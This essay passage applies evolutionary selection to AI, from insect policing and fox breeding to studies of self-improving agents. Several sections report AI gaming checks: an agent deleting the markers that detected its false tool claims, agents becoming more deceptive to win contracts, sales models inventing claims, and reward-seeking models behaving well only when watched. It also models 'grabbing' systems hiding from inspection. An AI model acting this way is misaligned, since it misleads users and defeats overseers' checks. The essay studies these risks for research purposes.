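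*Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014) reports that when nobody moved the eggs, workers removed 9.6% of the queen's eggs in cells for males and 4.1% of those in cells for workers over two days of the three-day egg stage. The queen soon laid new eggs in most of the emptied cells, so only about 1.5% of the cells of either kind lost an egg without getting another within three days.

Policing also discourages workers from laying in the first place. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate the share of workers that would lay eggs in a large colony without policing. If laying means doing no other work, and r is the relatedness between sisters, the share settles at

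(1 − r)/(1 + r).

Honeybee workers have an average relatedness of 0.3, and at that level theory predicts that 54% of them would lay eggs if there were no policing. When a colony loses its queen and policing stops, about 40% of workers lay, compared with no more than one in a thousand when a queen is present.

Across ten species of wasps and bees, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. In colonies with a queen, workers that were less closely related to each other reproduced less, the opposite of what kinship alone would predict. In colonies that had lost their queen, lower relatedness went with more reproduction, as expected. This is good evidence that coercion causes much of the worker restraint usually credited to family ties.

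Workers also control which larvae can become queens by rationing their food. About half of female honeybee larvae would gain by becoming queens, but only about one in 10,000 does. In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, larvae grow up in sealed cells with enough food to become either queens or workers. Up to 20% become queens, and the workers kill most of them. Coercion selects for ways around it. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in queenless colonies where policing has stopped, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill their own mother.

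A group is most secure when its parts can no longer reproduce alone. Biologists disagree about how this happened in insects. Jacobus Boomsma argues that permanent workers evolved only in families whose parents mated for life and let in no outside genes. A worker in such a family was as closely related to her siblings as she would have been to her own offspring, so there was little conflict to suppress. Bourke replies that a daughter who could still mate might have taken her mother's place. The daughter would have lost nothing by raising offspring instead of siblings, but her mother would have had grandchildren instead of more offspring, and grandchildren are half as closely related to her. He argues that workers lost the ability to mate only after a takeover had become unlikely to succeed, for example because colonies had grown large.

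### Cancer

Even a clone's cells do not stay identical, because they mutate as they divide. A mutant that keeps dividing despite signals to stop will leave more descendants than its neighbours. Thirty doublings turn one cell into about a billion, or roughly a gram of tumour. Selection inside the body keeps favouring the tumour's fastest-growing cells until the body dies, which kills the tumour too.

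Larger bodies have more cells that could become cancerous, so they need better defences. An elephant has dozens of times as many cells as a person but doesn't seem to get more cancer. One possible reason is that the elephant genome has about 20 copies of a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while the human genome has one.

A few cancers outlive the bodies they came from. Besides the facial cancer of Tasmanian devils, Rainey points to a venereal tumour that spreads between dogs and to cancers that spread among clams and mussels. A major transition can therefore partly reverse, but the cells that escape become parasites rather than returning to their ancestors' way of life.

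### Ants at war

An ant colony that has settled its internal conflicts can fight its neighbours more effectively. A sterile worker will have no offspring, so the colony loses only her labour when she dies. In one Southeast Asian species, workers burst their own bodies to cover an enemy in sticky poison.

Ant colonies don't always fight. In 1976, the biologist Bert Hölldobler described how hundreds of honeypot ants from rival colonies in the Arizona desert meet and display to each other on stiffened legs, with few injuries. If one colony is much stronger, its workers may raid the other's nest, kill the queen and carry off the young as slaves. Chimpanzees also kill mainly when they outnumber their victims.

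Argentine ants show how large a peaceful group can become. People have accidentally carried them to much of the world, and in southern Europe Tatiana Giraud and colleagues found one supercolony that stretched about 6,000 kilometres, from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain. Ants from its distant nests mix without fighting. Relatedness is near zero even within a nest, but the workers can't reproduce, so none can gain by laying her own eggs.

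The same ants fight at the borders between supercolonies. Melissa Thomas and colleagues visited such borders in California every week for six months and reported in 2006 that the fighting was persistent and often killed many workers. Peace between nests also makes the ants more dangerous to other species. In laboratory tests that David Holway and colleagues published in 1998, colonies grew larger beside a peaceful neighbour than beside a hostile one. Large numbers help Argentine ants drive out native ants.

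### Altruism and war in early humans

Choi and Bowles (2007, *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*) asked whether human generosity and human warfare could have evolved together. They simulated 20 groups, each with 26 members per generation. Each member separately inherited two traits, which determined whether they were altruists and whether they were tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them (parochial). Altruists gave up some of their own resources to produce something their whole group shared.

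Altruism and hostility toward other groups both put individuals at a disadvantage within their own group. Altruists, like the rhizobia that supply nitrogen, bear the whole burden of producing a benefit that idle members share. Hostile people miss the benefits of trading with other groups. Only people who are both altruistic and hostile fight, because others won't risk their lives for the group.

In each generation, every group meets another. The meeting is more likely to turn hostile when more of their members are hostile. A hostile meeting becomes a war with probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of fighters. If fighters make up 50% of one group and 30% of the other, for example, a hostile meeting leads to war 20% of the time. In that war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die, and if the stronger group wins, half of the losing group's survivors die too. The winners'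 offspring replace the dead. A quarter of each new generation then moves to a randomly chosen group.

Altruism and hostility could spread only together. They could do so because groups with many fighters replaced groups with few, even though each fighter would have had more offspring by not fighting. Over many generations, the population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the first, nearly everyone was tolerant and selfish, and there was little war. In the second, most people were generous to their own group and hostile to others, and 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. Shifts between the two states were rare and sudden. When nearly every group was full of fighters, wars became less common because the groups were evenly matched.

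The model shows that altruism and war could have evolved together under these assumptions, but not that they did. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics have challenged the assumptions used to apply the model to genetic evolution so heavily that most scholars now find that interpretation implausible. The model might still describe how attitudes change through culture, over a lifetime or a few generations.

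Böhm and his colleagues tested part of this cultural version on 193 fans of two rival German football clubs. Fans who were generous to fellow supporters spent more on helping their own side at the other's expense, and so did fans who favoured fellow supporters over rivals. But the more generous fans tended to favour their own side less when dividing money between a fellow supporter and a rival. Generosity can therefore contribute to a conflict without any dislike of outsiders.

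Selection can suppress conflict at one level and intensify it at another. Policing makes a beehive more productive, and Argentine ants from different nests don't fight one another, which gives them the numbers to overwhelm their neighbours. The same applies to copies of an AI model, so a developer who tests only how well they cooperate with one another would learn very little about how they would treat anyone else.

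## Whether machines that build their successors evolve

A computer can copy a program without error, so two copies of an AI model are more alike than any two ants from the same nest. This is a problem for the claim that AI will evolve, because natural selection can only act on differences between copies. If every copy is perfect, the machines could multiply for a very long time without changing.

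The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in 2007, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He was answering the technologist Perry Metzger, who had predicted that nature "bloody in tooth and claw" would move to a new level, because selection occurs wherever competitors with limited resources pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that these conditions are not enough, because the amount of selection matters and can be far too small to build anything.

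### Why exact copies hardly evolve

Selection builds complicated things such as eyes in small steps, and each useful change has to become common before the next can build on it. By Yudkowsky's figures, a new gene that gives a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading rather than dying out by accident, and if it does spread, that takes 768 generations. Cells copy DNA with only about one error per 100 million letters in each generation, so a useful gene stays intact long enough to spread.

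Corporations compete and occasionally produce spin-offs, but much of a company's character comes from its leading people, who can't be duplicated. If each spin-off keeps half of what made its parent distinctive, only a sixteenth is left after four generations, so the qualities that made the first company successful have little chance to accumulate. Rainey's imagined companies would not have this problem, because they would pass on their routines inside an AI system, which could be copied exactly.

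Nanodevices, hypothetical machines that would assemble copies of themselves atom by atom, could copy themselves so exactly that selection would have almost nothing to act on. Yudkowsky imagines one that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a variant that takes 999.99999 seconds. Even if each device contained only a billion atoms and could use every atom in the solar system, the devices would run out of material after about 160 doublings, in less than two days. By then the number of faster devices would have grown only about one part in a million more than the number of originals. After that, evolution could continue only if devices kept dying and making room for new ones.

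Designers can also keep faulty copies from working. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, Freitas and Merkle (2004) suggest building a checksum into the replication program. A checksum is a number calculated from a file that changes with almost any change to the file. If a new machine's instructions don't match the checksum, construction stops or the machine destroys itself. A 256-bit checksum has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so a random copying error has about 1 chance in 10⁷⁷ of going unnoticed. If a trillion trillion machines had each made one faulty copy every second since the Big Bang, the chance of any going unnoticed would be less than 1 in 10³⁵.

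A random change to an engineered machine usually breaks it. Living things can tolerate many small random changes because they descend from ancestors that survived such changes. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's conclusion that a molecular machine could copy itself without being able to evolve, and that building one that could evolve would be a separate and difficult project.

### What a checksum cannot catch

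A checksum protects only the instructions. Freitas and Merkle also discuss a robot arm with a defect that causes the same defect in every arm it helps to build. The defect would spread even if the instructions never changed, much as a prion, a misfolded protein, makes other proteins misfold. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen, but doubts that such defects would often make a machine copy itself much faster.

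However, a single copying error can make a machine dangerous if it disables something that restrains the machine. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined nanodevices that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If that circuit had a single inherited fault, the devices would multiply without limit, much as a mutant cell can start a tumour. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to doubt that copying errors would give machines complex new abilities, but a weaker reason to think the machines safe.

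Engineers who have worked on such a machine are less confident that they could prevent evolution. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben describe plans for machines that would build copies of themselves on the Moon, mostly from local materials. If each made two more in every generation, there would be about two million after 13 generations. To keep the instructions accurate, they would add error-correcting codes and store several copies, so that the machine could take a majority vote on each bit. If each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a vote among three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and a vote among five about once in 100 million. Spacecraft routinely achieve one error in a billion bits, which is better than the rate Ellery and Eiben give for human DNA.

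Ellery and Eiben still expect the machines to diverge eventually, since a low error rate slows evolution without stopping it. They therefore want people to be able to stop the machines from multiplying by cutting off either their salt, which would come from Earth, or metals such as tungsten, which would come from a central supply on the Moon. They also want to fix the machines' neural networks in advance so that the machines cannot learn, but admit that small differences in manufacture may require some adjustment.

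Their pessimism seems excessive for errors in stored instructions, because a long enough checksum could make them negligible. It is more reasonable for learning, because a machine that learns can change without any error.

### When the maker designs the change

AI developers do much of what Freitas and Merkle advise against. The two think machines are safer if they can't learn much from their surroundings, pass on what they have learned or exchange instructions with machines of other kinds. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and developers merge models and move skills between them. An AI system that designs a successor goes further, because it can change thousands of things at once, all of them meant to work, and calculate a new checksum for the result.

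Design therefore supplies the variety that faithful copying removes. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about companies, where people come up with the complicated ideas and bankruptcy only removes some of the results. Selection then contributes much less to the designs themselves than it does in animals, but it can still determine which designs become common.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to show that evolution doesn't depend on biology, separates these two influences. Multiplied through by the average number of successors, w̄, it reads

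w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

As before, z is a system's value for some trait and w is the number of successors it leaves. The covariance measures whether systems with higher values of the trait leave more successors. The other term measures how successors differ from their makers in that trait, and is zero for exact copies. When AI systems design their successors, this difference can be large, and its sign depends on what the makers are trying to achieve and how well they succeed.

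Suppose that 1% of AI systems have a design that grabs computing power whenever it can, and that this design multiplies 3% faster per generation than the rest. If successors always resemble their makers, the ratio of grabbing systems to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.03 each generation. Grabbing systems become the majority after about 156 generations. That would take 39 years with four new models a year, but only about five months if agents rewrote themselves every day.

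Suppose the makers inspect their successors and correct some of the grabbing ones. While the grabbing design is rare, its share falls only if they correct more than about 2.9% of its successors in each generation (1 − 1/1.03). If they correct only 2%, the design spreads until it makes up about 31% of the population. It stops there because its advantage over the average system shrinks as it becomes more common.

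A small but persistent bias in how AI systems design their successors can matter more than competition between the systems. Suppose grabbing brings no advantage, but 1% of the successors of ordinary systems turn out to be grabbing ones in each generation. Grabbing systems then make up more than half the population after 68 generations, less than half the time they took when they spread by multiplying faster.

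Boudry and Friederich expect planning to replace blind selection, while Müller and colleagues expect design to speed evolution up. Both could be right, but about different machines. A machine that understands its successors and cares what they are like can correct whatever competition favours. If it can't tell what it has built, or simply wants more successors, it produces more designs for competition to act on.

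### An AI system that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and her colleagues described in 2025, combines design with selection. It keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks an agent, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests that version on programming tasks. Versions that work join the archive and can become parents. Since the agents' job is programming, a better agent is also better at modifying agents. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same, and only the code that directed its work changed.

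Müller and colleagues think such methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem in which nobody sets the standard. Boudry replies that this is breeding, because people chose the programming tests and an agent's scores largely determine whether it produces offspring. None of the agents reproduces on its own outside the experiment. Boudry is right, since people control which variants reproduce.

But breeders who choose the test don't always get the trait they want. In another experiment, Zhang and her colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have run tools they hadn't run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the false claims.

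The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the software around a model. To build better models without human ideas, AI would also have to invent better training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

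### A race between the stars

Some writers expect competition to determine what intelligent machines are like in the very long run, whatever people choose now. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models an extreme case, in which colonists spread through space by sending out "seeds". A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows there and launches more seeds. The first to reach an empty oasis keeps it, because nobody can easily enforce property rights against seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Hanson assumes that colonists' aims vary or can change, and that each colony acts independently.

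Eventually, the colonists that can sustain the highest average speed occupy the frontier. If colonists at the front were still growing in number, some could launch sooner or fly further, lose more seeds as a result, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until, on average, only one seed from each oasis survives to colonise another, even if the oasis launches a million.

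Tougher seeds are a great advantage in this race. Suppose one seed in a trillion survives a journey and the danger is the same all along the way. If seeds could travel twice as far with the same losses, one in a million would survive that journey, and doubling their toughness again would raise this to one in a thousand.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. He suggests that such a wave could already have passed through our part of space, which would explain why nearby stars seem to have many unused resources and no visible inhabitants.

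The colonists are selfish in the biological sense, because they use up resources that others could have used. But they race rather than fight, like the varieties of wheat in Darwin's example. Hanson leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis, so we can't use his model to determine whether attacking one would benefit the attacker. The model doesn't depend on copying errors that create new abilities. If some colonists value speed above everything else from the start, selection can make them common at the frontier. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore weaker here than it is for nanodevices.

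In an April 1998 mailing-list post, Hanson wrote that it was unclear how much such colonists would mutate. In a 2019 paper, the astronomer Duncan Forgan modelled what might happen if self-copying space probes did mutate and some began to feed on others. People had suggested that such predators could explain why we see no alien probes. Forgan tested the idea by applying equations that ecologists use for predators and prey to a network of stars between which the probes could travel.

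Predators multiply by consuming ordinary probes, but when those probes become scarce, the predators decline and the probes can recover. Forgan found that large numbers of probes would generally survive, so predation is not a good explanation for their absence. His model assumes that working predators appear. A random error would hardly ever produce one from a probe with a good checksum, though someone could build one deliberately.

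### Whether values survive the race

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to minds that run on computers. Art, games and friendship take time and money. They may have helped our ancestors reproduce, but they might be a pure loss for digital minds competing with others that only work and multiply. Suppose two groups start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a little on enjoyment and grows by 9%. After 500 years, the first group is 96 times as large as the second.

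Bostrom also imagined minds that replace their own parts with more efficient modules until nobody in the economy is conscious, though it keeps growing. He argued that in some circumstances the only remedy would be a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that could change which traits bring success.

The researcher Carl Shulman replied in 2012 that agents who care about happiness can keep up by being patient. They can expand as fast as everyone else and spend resources on what they value only once there is nothing left to claim. Until then, they need to carry little more than an instruction to change course. Shulman suggested that this might slow their probes by as little as a trillionth. After 10 billion light years they would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than the difference luck would make. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently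 out of reach, so the race would end before such a small disadvantage could add up.

Hanson agreed that this could work but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi credits Shulman with the first version of the argument he knows of, and adds that people might have to consume less now for benefits in the very distant future.

Shulman's reply is convincing if the instruction survives unchanged. Error correction makes that quite plausible for copies, but it is less certain for successors that redesign themselves many times. The strategy also fails if colonies that stop to enjoy themselves can't defend what they hold against those that are still expanding.

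Even if patience works, it protects the colonists' values but doesn't make them behave any better during the race. A patient agent that loves happiness would use up resources as quickly as one that only wants to multiply, and anyone in its way would have trouble telling the two apart. Agents with cruel aims could be patient too. If patience is almost no disadvantage in the race, selection has little effect on what the colonists finally do with the universe. That depends on what their first makers wanted and how faithfully each generation preserved it.

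### What could stop the selection

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win territorial fights with them. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer.

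Competition seems to have less control over people's lives today. Assadi thinks one reason is that technology keeps changing conditions before the most competitive practices can take over. A 3% advantage that lasted only ten generations would raise the grabbing AI design's share from 1% to 1.3%. If technological change eventually slows, selection will have more time to act.

Assadi thinks it is hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of three things: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. This gives a minimum probability for such a future, provided that humanity does not die out or lose power to AI first:

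P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

For example, someone who puts these at 60%, 70% and 70% should think an evolutionary future at least 29% likely. The figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The formula depends on the assumption that nothing else would work, but it shows that anyone who dismisses an evolutionary future has to be very confident about at least one of the three.

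A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but nobody wants. AI might help it preserve a society's values, because AI systems needn't age and people could reset any whose goals had drifted. However, Assadi warns that a global tyranny might be unusually stable, because it would have no rivals to overtake it and its rulers would have no freer countries to compare it with.

Hanson (2008) also thinks the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Independent powers might coordinate strongly enough without a world government. Some people expect advanced AI systems to make binding agreements easily by showing each other their code, but Assadi points out that a neural network's code may be no more transparent to it than our brains are to us. Rivals could also build machines together to enforce a treaty, though they would have to trust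 the software.

A programming contest in 2015 showed how difficult that could be. Contestants had to write an honest-looking program for checking nuclear warheads before disarmament. The winning program could be made to accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

A strong enough defence makes agreement unnecessary. The sea probably protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands from farmers until ships could reach them, and the growing distances between groups of galaxies may one day protect whoever lives there. AI systems that share networks and data centres have no such distance between them, so they would need another kind of protection, such as the encapsulation Miller and Drexler proposed.

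Imperfect coordination can still be useful. In the grabbing example, makers who corrected 3% of the grabbing successors in every generation would keep the design rare. But this assumes that all grabbing systems are equally easy to find. Any that can hide from inspection will keep multiplying 3% faster than everything else.

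## What human selection does to animals and AI systems

A developer that discards AI systems it dislikes is doing what animal breeders have always done. In the best-known attempt to breed an animal for its behaviour, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out in 1959 to produce friendly foxes. He started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia, and his colleague Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment near Novosibirsk in Siberia.

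### Breeding foxes for friendliness

When a fox pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. The team repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old, and then graded it. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit. Those in the next class let people handle them but showed no friendliness, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation the team had to add a higher class, the "elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do.

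In each generation, the team allowed no more than about 5% of the male foxes and 20% of the females to breed. The team did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change would be mostly inherited. Trut reported in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that 18% of pups were elite in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. After 30 to 35 generations, the figure was 70% to 80%.

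A standard formula in animal breeding explains why this went so quickly:

R = h²S.

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the chosen parents exceed their generation's average, and R is how much the average rises in the next generation. The heritability, h², is roughly the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes. Trut put it at about 35% for the foxes' defensive reaction to people. If friendliness followed a bell curve, the best 5% of males would average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and the best 20% of females about 1.4, so S would be about 1.7 and R about 0.6. Ten generations at that rate would raise the average by six standard deviations, a level that fewer than one founder in a billion would have reached. Real populations slow down as they use up their genetic variation, but selection this strict still changes a population far faster than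 the 3% advantages Yudkowsky had in mind.

Around 1970 the institute started a second line by breeding the foxes that reacted most aggressively to people. Their descendants snarl and lunge at anyone who approaches the cage. To separate inheritance from upbringing, researchers gave newborn pups to foster mothers from the other line and moved embryos between tame and aggressive females. The pups still behaved much like their genetic parents. The breeders had therefore made one line docile and the other vicious by choosing which foxes reproduced.

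The tame foxes also changed in ways that nobody had selected for. Biologists call traits correlated if they tend to change together, for example because the same genes affect both. About 12% of the tame foxes had a white patch on the head and 9% had a tail that curled into a circle, while each trait appeared in less than 1% of ordinary farm foxes. Floppy ears, the most famous example, were hardly more common in the tame foxes than in ordinary ones (0.23% against 0.17%).

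In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged the popular account of the experiment, in which wild foxes became doglike within a few decades. The founders' ancestors came from Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the late nineteenth century. Some of those Canadian foxes were already friendly and had white patches. Trut herself had written that the founders were tamer than wild foxes. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how long domesticating a wild animal takes, or about whether white patches and curly tails come with tameness. But the founders' history can't explain why the tame and aggressive lines differ so much, because both came from farm stock.

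### A market that paid for the wrong thing

Belyaev measured the trait he wanted to breed for. People who choose AI systems often measure something easier, such as price, and may change other traits without meaning to. Pilgrim and colleagues designed their simulated markets to show how this can happen.

In each round, all twenty agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement got a reworded version of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors, picked at random. The team ran each market ten times.

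In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. An agent that is right with probability a can expect to earn

100 − 500(1 − a)

per round, so it has to be right more than 80% of the time to make money. By the last round, average accuracy was 94%. In the token market, each token of output cost one unit and mistakes cost nothing. An agent that wrote fewer than 100 tokens therefore made money even if it was always wrong. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy ended at 10%.

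The evolved instructions are in plain English, so the changes are easy to see. Late agents in the accuracy market had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market had "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

The token market didn't penalise accuracy. Accuracy fell because language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, which takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold described the general effect in 1983. If selection acts directly on only the first of two traits, the second changes by

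Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁,

where β₁ is the strength of selection on the first trait and G₁₂ measures how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together. In the token market, β₁ was negative because long answers lost money, and G₁₂ was positive, so accuracy had to fall.

Rewording could also have changed the agents without any selection. To check, the team ran a neutral condition with no payments, removing two agents at random each round and replacing them with reworded copies of random survivors. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% and token use from 310 to 383. Neither change was statistically significant over ten runs, but both suggest that rewording tends to produce longer instructions and more careful answers. If so, about half of the improvement in the accuracy market might have happened without selection. The fall in accuracy in the token market looks even more striking, because selection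 there worked against this tendency. Accuracy in that market ended 57 percentage points below the neutral condition.

Selection was also harsher in the token market, where about two agents went bankrupt each round, compared with fewer than one in the accuracy market. In eight of the token market's ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the team adjusted some settings in a pilot. The agents didn't trade or communicate, and customers couldn't leave after getting a wrong answer. Real buyers of arithmetic would quickly notice errors. The danger is greater where mistakes are hard to spot, as in legal advice or a long research report, and most users of AI do pay for tokens in some way.

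### Winning over an audience

Customers' approval can also be a poor measure of quality. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes and attention on social media. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for a product from its Amazon description. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers, each with a different life story, who commented on the pitches and chose one. Training then made the model more likely to write pitches like the winner. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The election and social media tasks worked the same way, with candidates' biographies and news articles in place of product descriptions.

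Selection here acted on pieces of text rather than on a population of models. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims. The results with text feedback were:

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Messages with false claims, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
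| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election task and more often encouraged unsafe behaviour on social media.

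El and Zou mostly stress relative increases, which can make small changes look large. Qwen's false sales pitches rose by 40%, but only from about 9 to 13 in 1,024. Its false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to dismiss. Some results also depended on the audience. When the simulated people had demographic profiles instead of life stories, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

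Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they chose only once and never received the product. A customer who discovers that the silicone case is plastic can return it and leave a bad review, so repeat business would discourage at least some of these falsehoods. Companies can also restrict such training. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, the company's system rejected the job, though they found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

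### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also become more deceptive by learning from its own failures. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its real skills, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the agents' claims, and another GPT-4o agent compared them with the truth. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

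When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after one revision, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%. All six models in the study won more often and deceived in more of their turns. But they had made false claims in at least 84% of sessions before any revision, so the revision mostly refined existing behavior. Wins rose much more than deception did, and better salesmanship could explain much of the improvement.

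The agents could win without aiming at deception. When the researchers told them to revise towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest. Under that instruction, Gemini and another model, Kimi K2, deceived in a smaller share of their turns than they otherwise did, but still made more than five false claims per session. Strategies that aimed at deception worked better in scenarios the agents had not seen, perhaps because a lie about one's skills works for almost any contract, while an honest bid has to fit the job.

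Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, Maynard Smith and Price's term, but their experiment didn't test whether an honest mutant could spread among deceivers. Each agent revised itself once, and no agent left more copies of itself than another. The clients also had no memory of earlier lies, which removes the main reason for honesty between strangers who expect to meet again.

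### Selection inside training

Companies select behaviour long before any customer sees a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This can produce a model that does what its developers intend, or a reward-seeker, which works out what the grader will score highly and does that. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

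To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave models false beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the developers value. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task. The team then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

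| | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences more often on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The model's choices changed comparatively little during training when the conflict was between users and the company's leadership. This suggests that later versions had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than more inclined to act on whatever they read.

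The result may not hold for every model. The o3 versions lacked the safety training that companies give models before release, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project by a LessWrong user, tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

A reward-seeking model can behave well. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that sees how to pass a programming test by cheating but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. A breeder who judges by behaviour would keep this model. This example weakens Boudry and Friederich's reply that only an already selfish AI would fake docility. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might pursue reward for its own sake, so training could teach it to behave well only when watched, even if it had no prior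 drive to survive or dominate.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The Price equation addresses a similar question for populations. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Reward-seeking may be one such strategy, which could explain why training would favour it.

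Suppose a model gets 10,000 rewards during training, spread roughly evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn about 1,000 of them. With 1,000 kinds, it can earn only about 10. Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward, can earn rewards on every kind of task, so its advantage over narrow tricks grows with variety. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, found that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

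However, "do what the developers intend" also works everywhere, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. The advantage comes from the grader's mistakes, because the reward-seeker scores higher each time the grader rewards something the developers did not want. More varied training could therefore be quite safe with a very accurate grader and dangerous with an inaccurate one.

Correlated traits can also help developers. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained models for traits such as truthfulness and found that the models also did better on other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien got the same result with one open model, but much weaker results with others.

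### Did the breeders get what they chose?

People decided what counted as success in all these AI experiments, so Boudry could fairly call them breeding. For a Darwinian account of deception, he requires that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations and that their deceptiveness be heritable. None of the experiments meets this standard. Pilgrim's agents did reproduce and compete over many rounds, but carelessness spread among them, not deception.

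Hendrycks doesn't need to meet that standard, however. His argument requires only that competition spread harmful traits while people are still in control, and this happened in the token market. Boudry answers that such harm comes from human intentions. That explains addictive cigarettes better than it explains the token market, because a tobacco company wants its customers addicted, but someone who pays for arithmetic by the token doesn't want wrong answers.

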